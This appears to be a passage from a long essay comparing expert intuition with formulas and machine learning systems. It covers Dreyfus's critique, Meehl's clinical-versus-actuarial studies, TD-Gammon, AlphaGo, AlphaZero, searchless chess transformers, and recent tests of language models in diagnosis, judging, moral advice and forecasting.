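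In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse*, Gobet (2018) objected that every player's spoken record in de Groot's standard experiment contains search, and that at least one of the positions was so ordinary that several players noticed that it resembled positions they knew. He also found that the Dreyfus brothers contradicted themselves about unusual situations, writing in one place that experts then calculate and in another that they only reflect on their intuitions. Rousse and Dreyfus later separated the two cases. An expert who meets something so new that no way of seeing it comes to mind falls back on rules and calculation, as a learner does. An expert who already has an intuition may test it, compare it with another or look for what it leaves out.

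That removes the contradiction, but it makes the claim about normal conditions hard to test. If every situation in which an expert stops to think counts as abnormal, no observation could refute the claim. De Groot's players, however, had plenty of time to choose a move and were told to say what they were thinking, which would encourage anyone to deliberate. Players who do well at ten seconds a move show that fast recognition accounts for much of their skill, but further thought may still add to it. The most plausible view is Gobet's conclusion in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* that skill at chess combines intuition with deliberate search. This also fits Klein's fire commanders, who recognised first and then checked.

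### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied its successes, expected to disagree in their joint paper, but they agreed that an intuition is likely to be sound only under two conditions. The situation must contain signs that reliably indicate what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

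Firefighting and much of nursing meet both conditions. A building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and the fire commander soon finds out if he was wrong. Picking shares fails the first condition, because if public information showed that a share would rise, its price would already have risen. Long-term political forecasting fails it too. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared such forecasts in 2005, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Intuition can be sound even when chance affects the outcome. A good poker player loses many hands, but the signs he has learned to read improve his results over an evening.

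Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and each case seemed to confirm his intuition.

The same person may have sound intuitions about one part of a job and poor ones about another. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists. A nurse who quickly recognizes that a patient is getting worse may be poor at predicting which patients will return to hospital within a year, because she seldom learns what happened to them.

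A false intuition comes to mind in the same way as a true one, and a person may feel equally sure of both. In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced that he knew how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Simple arithmetic can produce the same kind of false confidence. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, although checking it takes a few seconds.

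### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The forecasts were about outcomes such as who would succeed at college or reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

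A much larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and there was no clear difference in 65. Ties were the most common result, but they still reflect poorly on the experts, whose time and training are expensive.

Even crude formulas can predict well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, discusses a committee that admitted graduate students to the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding up each applicant's undergraduate grades, test scores and college quality with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The comparison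 is somewhat unfair to the committee because only admitted students received later ratings, so the figures left out the applicants it rated worst, whom it may have judged correctly. Still, the same pattern appeared in other data sets without this problem.

Dawes thought experts were still useful because people are good at choosing what information to look at, though bad at combining it. Somebody had to know, for example, that grades matter and that higher grades are better. These studies therefore don't refute Hubert Dreyfus's point about relevance, because people, not formulas, decided which facts were relevant.

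### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula built to imitate an expert can be more accurate than the expert. He had 29 clinicians use personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula using the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

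Suppose, for example, that a doctor estimates patients' risk of deteriorating, and that the true risk depends only on how many of four warning signs they have. The doctor relies on the signs but slightly underrates their importance, and his estimates also vary with his mood and with the previous patient. The model, the straight line that best fits his five estimates, is 14 + 8 × the number of signs.

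| Warning signs | True risk (%) | Doctor's estimate (%) | Model of the doctor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 46 | 38 |
| 4 | 50 | 42 | 46 |

The doctor's estimates are wrong by 5.6 points on average, and the model's by 2.4, even though the model was fitted to his estimates rather than to the true risks. Like the doctor, the model gives the signs too little weight, adding 8 points per sign instead of 10. But it applies that weight consistently, so it always rates a patient with four signs above one with three, whereas the doctor rated one such patient lower.

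The general rule is simple if whatever the model leaves out of the judge's decisions is pure noise, unrelated to the outcome:

judge's accuracy = model's accuracy × agreement between judge and model

Here accuracy means the correlation with the true outcome, and agreement means the correlation between the judge's decisions and the model's. If the model's accuracy is 0.40 and the agreement is 0.80, the judge's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Since agreement is never more than 1, the judge cannot be more accurate than the model.

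But some of what the model leaves out may be insight. The doctor might have noticed that two signs together are far more dangerous than either alone, which a weighted sum can't capture. The rule above omits this kind of insight, which may let the doctor beat the model. So Goldberg's result indicates that, for his task, clinicians lost more through inconsistency than they gained through insight. It does not prove that they have no insight beyond a weighted sum. The margin was also small. According to Dawes's figures, the average clinician's accuracy was 0.28 and the average model's was 0.31.

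### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to trusting formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will disregard the formula. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Dreyfus's example of a horse with an allergy is the same kind of case.

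Meehl agreed that an expert should overrule the formula here, but he worried that experts see such exceptions where there are none. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula's conclusion, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Grove and colleagues' review also supports this concern. If experts were good at spotting decisive facts, they should have gained most when they could interview the person, but they did worse relative to formulas in those studies. An interview supplies many vivid details, but few matter as much as a broken leg.

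Yet a count of right answers can hide the rare cases that the objection is about. A hospital might see 1,000 ordinary patients and five with a rare, deadly condition that no formula covers. A formula that gets 80 per cent of the ordinary patients right and misses all five rare cases is right 800 times. A doctor who gets 75 per cent of the ordinary patients right and catches all five is right 755 times. The formula scores higher even though the five patients it misses die. Meehl's evidence shows that experts should overrule a formula much less often than they would like, but it doesn't show that a hospital can do without someone able to overrule it.

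Kahneman and Klein also warn against taking the results as proof that experts are incompetent. Most of the studies concerned outcomes that nobody can predict well, and the formulas were often wrong too. Formulas do better in such conditions because statistical analysis can find weak connections in the data, and a formula applies them every time. The studies did not show clinicians missing strong signs that the formulas used. People generally find strong signs where they exist and feedback is good. Kahneman and Klein want a person to supervise any formula that replaces human judgement, although they admit that people become less watchful once a machine is in charge.

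### How predictable are people?

People who argue that machines can never have judgement often contrast a predictable machine with an unpredictable person. Some human unpredictability comes from responding to particulars that no formula has captured, but some is a defect, as when Goldberg's clinicians varied in ways that made them less accurate.

Experts also judge the same case differently. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters set prices for the same customers. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases. The judges unanimously agreed to imprison the offender in only three of them.

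This kind of disagreement makes a decision hard to predict for someone who knows only the case. A lawyer who also knows that the judge is severe can do better, because consistent severity is quite predictable. But the lawyer cannot predict how the same judge would vary from one day to the next.

In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, a model that predicts individual choices. They fine-tuned one of Meta's language models on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The tasks included gambling, memory tests and learning which of several slot machines pays best. Centaur received the instructions and everything a participant had done so far, and had to predict the next choice.

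In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than the models psychologists had built for that task. Its average error, on the same logarithmic measure as for language models, was about 0.44, against about 0.56 for the specialised models. That is roughly like giving each actual choice a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option. People's individual choices in the laboratory are therefore partly predictable, but a good deal remains that no current model predicts.

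Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), tested its memory for strings of digits. Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions for some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur still largely gave the answers that suited the original task, whereas a person given different instructions would have followed them. It had apparently learned patterns in the experimental records as well as something about how people choose.

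These results count against Centaur as a theory of the mind more than as a forecaster, since a forecast can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with how the person decided. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur produce whole series of choices by itself, without showing it what a real participant had done at each step, and its behaviour differed systematically from that of people. This does count against it as a forecaster, because it means that much of its success depends on seeing a person's latest choices and predicting only the next one. The experiments also gave participants a short list of options, whereas a nurse with a worrying patient and a busy doctor has to think of the options herself.

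## Can a machine learn a skill that nobody can write down?

A machine can learn a skill that nobody has put into words. Engineers write exact instructions for the training, but much the same instructions can be used for backgammon, chess or medical records. The system learns the skill itself from examples of experts' decisions or, where a task has a clear result, from its own trial and error. Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can tell, therefore does not have to prevent machines from learning such skills. Board games provided the first convincing tests because the winner of a game is clear.

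### Temporal-difference learning and TD-Gammon

A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and the result does not show which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by training a program to estimate the value of each position, meaning the chance of winning from there. After a move, the program compares its value for the old position with its value for the new one. The later estimate is usually more accurate, because the game is nearer its end, so the program moves the earlier estimate a little towards it:

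new value = old value + step size × (value of next position − old value)

Suppose the program values a position at 0.50 and the position it leads to at 0.62. With a step size of 0.1, the first value becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.512. At the end of the game, the result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, replaces the next value, so a position valued at 0.90 just before a win rises to 0.91. In later games, the values of positions that lead to it move towards 0.91, and over many games the results spread back to the early moves that helped cause them.

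Backgammon has far too many positions for a program to store a value for each, so Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used a small neural network to estimate each position's value. Each correction adjusted the network's weights, which also changed its output for other positions that shared features with the one just evaluated. The network could therefore estimate values for positions that had never come up in training. To choose a move, his program, TD-Gammon, tried each legal move and took the one that led to the position with the highest value.

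TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. It began with random weights, and its first games could last hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in an ordinary game. After a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting an opponent's exposed piece. Dreyfus reported in 1992 that, after hundreds of thousands of games, it played as well as a strong tournament player, although nobody had given it principles of play or examples of correct moves. When Tesauro added eight hand-designed features to its description of the board, it came close to grandmaster level.

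By 1993 a version had played about 1.5 million games against itself, with some 80 million corrections like the one above. It lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Forty games are too few to rank two players closely in a game with dice, but a much weaker program would have been very unlikely to come so close. Experts also changed some of their opening moves after studying the program's choices. The program shows that most of a skill can come from practice, but not that a machine can do without human knowledge altogether, because the best version relied partly on features that a person had designed.

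### AlphaGo and move 37

Go was harder for computers than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and strong players often explain a move only by saying that it makes good shape. Deep Blue's makers had written a formula for judging who was ahead in chess, but nobody had managed to write a useful one for Go.

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described their solution, AlphaGo, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). AlphaGo used two main networks. The policy network received a position and gave a probability for every possible move. They first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy by having it play against other versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position,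 and they trained it on the results of these self-play games.

Both networks were useful without any search through future moves. The improved policy network, evaluating the board once per move, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest free Go program of the time. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move. A single assessment by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the game out many times with the policy network's moves and counting the wins, and it needed about 15,000 times less computing. The full program searched ahead, using the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to help judge the resulting positions. This is broadly similar to how Gary Klein's fire commanders worked, recognising first and then checking.

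In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally thought gave the opponent too much territory. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and lost the game. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, later found that the policy network had assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to a human player choosing that move.

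Move 37's low probability complicates the common claim that the move proves machine intuition. The network trained to imitate people gave it a chance of about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo played it because its search and its assessments of the resulting positions favoured it. Copying experts' choices would therefore not have been enough, and the program also needed to practise against itself and look ahead. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that the network had rated about as unlikely, AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won.

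### Chess without search

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess and Go without any human games. It too combined networks with search, so its success did not show how much of its strength came from fast assessment alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* by switching off the search in AlphaZero and in Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on AlphaZero's principles. The ratings below come from a tournament between programs. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points against them.

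| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added more than 400 points to the better network in each case. This supports Fernand Gobet's view that chess skill combines recognition with calculation, at least for these programs.

Ruoss and colleagues then trained their own networks to play without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. The chess program Stockfish 16, which does search, spent a twentieth of a second on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken one computer about 24 years. The largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million weights. It learned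 to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given move in a given position, and during a game it played the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have done this from memory, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

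The network saw only the current position, so it could not tell when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In a completely won position, it gave many moves a close to 100 per cent chance of winning, so it could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's best moves in such positions, so the network did not earn its rating entirely on its own. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

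This experiment is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than TD-Gammon, because its teacher was a program with a written search procedure. But it also shows that training can compress slow calculation into a fast assessment. The same seems to happen in chess masters who, after analysing many positions, can play well at ten seconds a move. "Without search" means only that nobody programmed a search into the network, and some of its many layers may do something like looking ahead.

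Later networks did better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes networks designed for playing strength. One of them could recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break through, and found the only move that saved the game.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero had learned things about chess that people did not know, its knowledge was tacit, much like a nurse's. It showed in the moves, but neither the program nor its makers could put it into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to people.

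They represented each concept as a weighted sum of the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes a position. To find a concept, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines that its search had rated lower, and looked for a sum that used as few of the numbers as possible and was higher all along the preferred line. They kept a concept only if studying examples of it helped another program play similar positions, and if it appeared to contain information missing from human games.

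In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks were well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would have continued the attack. AlphaZero moved the queen away and began to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This took pressure off the king and gave Black time to respond, yet it was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions like this, then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that all four improved. The sample was very small, and practice may explain part of the gain because the researchers compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier results.

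The researchers found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them. Their closest attempt for the concept above was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. So they taught the concepts by example, just as the police in Michael Polanyi's account helped witnesses describe a face by showing them pictures. People apparently learned tacit knowledge from a machine without anyone putting it into words.

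### Can a language model write down what experts know?

Language models can also help uncover tacit knowledge by analysing what experts do and describing it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with 700 conversations, collected by other researchers, from online mathematics lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake, such as giving 99 as the value of 6 × 9 + 2, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

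The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The version they later showed to novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort at the start, asking questions that lead towards the right answer, and ending with encouragement.

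They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them different guidance, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. The final results covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance given to the novices | Points below the experts |
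|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written after reading 320 conversations | −0.09 |

With the steps drawn from conversations, the novices scored about as well as the experts. These steps scored about half a point higher than the experts' own, a statistically significant difference. Reading the conversations evidently mattered, because without them GPT-4o wrote steps that were no better than the experts'.

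But almost all of this advantage was in the scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was too small to rule out chance. About 60 per cent of the replies in the successful group began with something like "Good try". An expert tutor could easily tell a beginner to praise a child's effort. The interview framework listed encouragement as only one of about ten options within a step, so it may have been poor advice for beginners rather than a measure of what experts can explain.

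In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the steps from the conversations did no better overall than general teaching tips from two university web pages, although they did lead to more useful replies. GPT-4o had also written the steps and given the main scores, so Cho and colleagues checked its scoring by asking eight experienced tutors to rate 40 replies. The tutors' ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71. Scoring by a model from another company gave similar results, but nobody measured whether any child learned more.

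The study therefore gives good evidence that a language model can turn examples of expert work into helpful advice, but little evidence that it recovered knowledge the experts could not state. Interviewers had already done something similar with nurses who cared for newborns by taking them through particular cases.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus thought neural networks were a more plausible account of skill than facts and rules, and that reinforcement learning was a step in the right direction. But he expected networks to run into the problem of common sense in another form, and wrote that the approach was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

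Dreyfus's main objection was about generalisation. A network should treat new cases like old cases of the same type, but the examples do not determine what counts as the same type. Dreyfus told a story about an army project to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly sorted photographs it had not seen in training, then failed completely on a new set. Someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source and the story may be a legend, but the reasoning is sound. "Contains a tank" and "taken in sunshine" fitted every training picture equally well, so nothing in the training favoured the answer the army wanted.

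Engineers can reduce this risk by designing the network so that it can only generalise in ways they consider sensible. Dreyfus replied that the good sense would then be the designer's, and that the network would fail in situations the designer had not considered. He thought a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, and perhaps human needs and a human body, to generalise as people do.

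He made a related objection to training on experts' examples, arguing that the person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence and the network only captures it in its weights. This applies quite well to the chess network that learned from Stockfish, but not to AlphaZero, which learned without examples from experts and became better than any of them.

Dreyfus also doubted that a program could learn which features of a situation are relevant. A feature may matter only in combination with others, and there are far too many combinations for a program to keep statistics on each. Neural networks do not need a separate record for every combination, because training can build useful combinations inside their layers. Dreyfus had asked whether a network that learned chess would detect the features that masters think about, such as an unbalanced pawn structure. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues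 (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many such features.

Researchers took the numbers inside AlphaZero's network for up to 100,000 positions and tried to predict human chess concepts from weighted sums of them. The concepts ranged from whether a player is in check to how serious the threats are. Before training, these predictions were mostly poor. For many concepts, they began to improve quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, although the network had never seen a human game. This method shows that the network contains the information, but not whether it uses that information to choose moves. As AlphaZero became stronger, its internal numbers matched the Stockfish chess engine's measure of threats less closely, so it may have developed a different concept.

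Dreyfus was therefore wrong to forecast little progress in the foreseeable future. His warning that networks may not generalise as people do has held up much better, even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it easily. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo did nothing to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

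A competent player would have seen that the ring was in danger. KataGo had played millions of games, but positions like this had presumably been too rare for it to learn from. Its skill matched human understanding in ordinary positions but failed in one where a person's would not. So a network can outplay people without generalising as they do, but its success in familiar situations is weak evidence of how it will act in strange ones.

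### What games supply and life often does not

Dreyfus also noticed that the rules of a game supply the score that reinforcement learning needs, while most human situations have no such rule. He thought people rely on their needs and emotions instead.

Games also allow almost unlimited practice. TD-Gammon could lose hundreds of thousands of games without consequence, and its simulated board behaved exactly like a real one. Few environments could better meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for sound intuition.

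A hospital cannot let a network learn when to call the doctor by making mistakes with a million patients. The network can learn from records instead, but these show only what happened after the decisions staff made. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from such records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real because doctors knew these patients were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the program to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

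Language models avoid part of this difficulty because ordinary text supplies the correct next word at every step, which gives them a vast number of examples from almost every subject people write about. But the training score measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, not whether the writer's judgement was good. Developers therefore often ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The people comparing answers do not have to explain their choices, so their tacit knowledge can influence the model without being written down. They do have to recognise a good answer, however, and in hard cases experts may disagree about which answer that is.

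## How do current systems compare with experts when judgement is needed?

To compare a machine with an expert, researchers need a way to tell which of them was right. In forecasting, they can wait and see what happens. In medicine, what happens to the patient later often shows whether a diagnosis was right, although good treatment can hide a wrong one. For court rulings, moral advice or research papers, researchers usually have to ask other people to rate the work, so a high score may mean only that the machine produced what those people like.

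### Diagnosis from written records

Language models now do better than many doctors at diagnosing disease from a written account of the patient. Medical Economics describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists, who worked on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9 per cent. A Microsoft system, also from 2025, was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. But the physicians in Microsoft's test had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which hospital doctors can normally use. Rare diseases also favour a system trained on far more text than any doctor has read.

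The gap is smaller on more ordinary cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior doctors, but no senior doctors, on the records of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital from January to May 2025. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 86 per cent and the junior doctors in 77.5 per cent.

In April 2026 Peter Brodeur and colleagues published a broader set of tests in the journal *Science*. They gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, classic teaching cases and the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. M3 Global Research reports that the model's answers included the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, about 80 per cent of the time, and that the model did better than the doctors. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex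 Medical Cases* (2026), it also did better at deciding what to do next in an emergency.

In all these tests, someone had already examined the patient and written down what seemed important, as doctors had to do for MYCIN. The results are therefore good evidence that models can combine medical facts as well as doctors can, but weaker evidence that they can find the relevant facts, which is the problem Hubert Dreyfus raised.

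### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system that collects some of the facts itself. AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, questioned patients by text before their urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. Eight weeks later, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included it in its list of possibilities in 90 per cent of cases and in its top three in 75 per cent. AMIE evidently asked useful questions, but a list of possible diagnoses doesn't settle which disease to treat first, and a text chatbot cannot see that someone looks ill.

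*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma, often with no senior colleague to ask. The model read each officer's notes during the consultation and offered advice automatically. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts decided which treatments had failed within 14 days.

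Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the model and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model. The raw and adjusted results probably favour different groups because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the model and only 401 to the other. Chance could explain the adjusted difference too, since the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

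Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had access to the model. Better plans may have made little difference to outcomes because about 98 per cent of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. The clinics also had unusually good quality control, so the same model might help more elsewhere.

In the trial, the model raised a red alert when an officer's entries looked wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent. In 71.6 per cent of cases, the experts thought the officer's choice whether to follow the advice was unjustified. This recalls Paul Meehl's worry that people who can overrule a formula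 do so too often, though the officers had met the patients and the experts presumably had only the records. Because the officers often didn't fully follow the advice, the trial is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would have done alone.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it for rheumatic diseases worked faster but were no more accurate, so a model that outperforms doctors in tests does not necessarily make the doctors who use it more accurate.

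### Judges and precedent

Courts are supposed to follow precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same point of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o does so by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. GPT-4o and the judges decided the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case file had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Comparing the versions shows how much each feature changes the ruling.

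Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved similarly in the original experiment, while judges had responded to the defendant and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, without success. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one who decides only by the legal rules.

Whether this makes GPT-4o better or worse than the judges depends on why sympathy affected the judges' rulings. Their experience may have helped them see that following precedent strictly would be unjust to this defendant. If so, on the Dreyfus brothers' account of skill, GPT-4o and the students are both still at an early stage, where learners rely on rules. But the judges may instead have favoured a man they liked, and a fair court should not treat a war criminal better because he is likeable. The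 experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody has an independent measure of the right ruling.

The sample is also small. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the file, so about eight saw each version, and all 31 decided the same appeal. Posner himself does not expect models to replace judges soon, although he thinks they already influence legal decisions, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture he gave.

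### Moral advice

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans who read both rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

As the word "perceived" in the title indicates, the study measured how the advice came across to its raters, who were members of the public. People can prefer advice because it is clear and considerate, even if a philosopher would find a flaw in its reasoning. Similarly, when GPT-4o wrote guidance for novice mathematics tutors, nearly all the gain was in how caring the replies seemed. A columnist writes to interest his readers as well as to advise one of them. Anyone who writes to a newspaper has also already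 noticed that they face a moral problem and chosen which facts to mention, which is often the harder part of moral judgement.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison, because the answer is unknown when the question opens and can be checked later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

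Machines have quickly caught up with people at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. According to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), the best bot came 25th in June 2025. In the next cup, a system called Mantic came eighth out of 549 and was the first bot to reach the top ten. In 2026 an AI entrant won one of the cups.

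Winning a cup is less conclusive than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the cup as having about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal, and luck matters a great deal over so few. If unrelated events each have a 75 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent and one who always says 80 per cent are equally good, because their expected Brier scores are the same. Yet over fifty questions, luck will typically separate their average scores by about 0.012. Metaculus scores its tournaments differently, but the same problem arises with any scoring rule.

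Metaculus ran a larger tournament from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and compared the best bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that the professionals were still narrowly ahead. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, so building a strong forecasting bot no longer takes a company's resources. Astral Codex Ten also put the best AI systems slightly behind the best people, at about 31 points to 36, and expected them to catch up in about six months. A few top human forecasters told its author that they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

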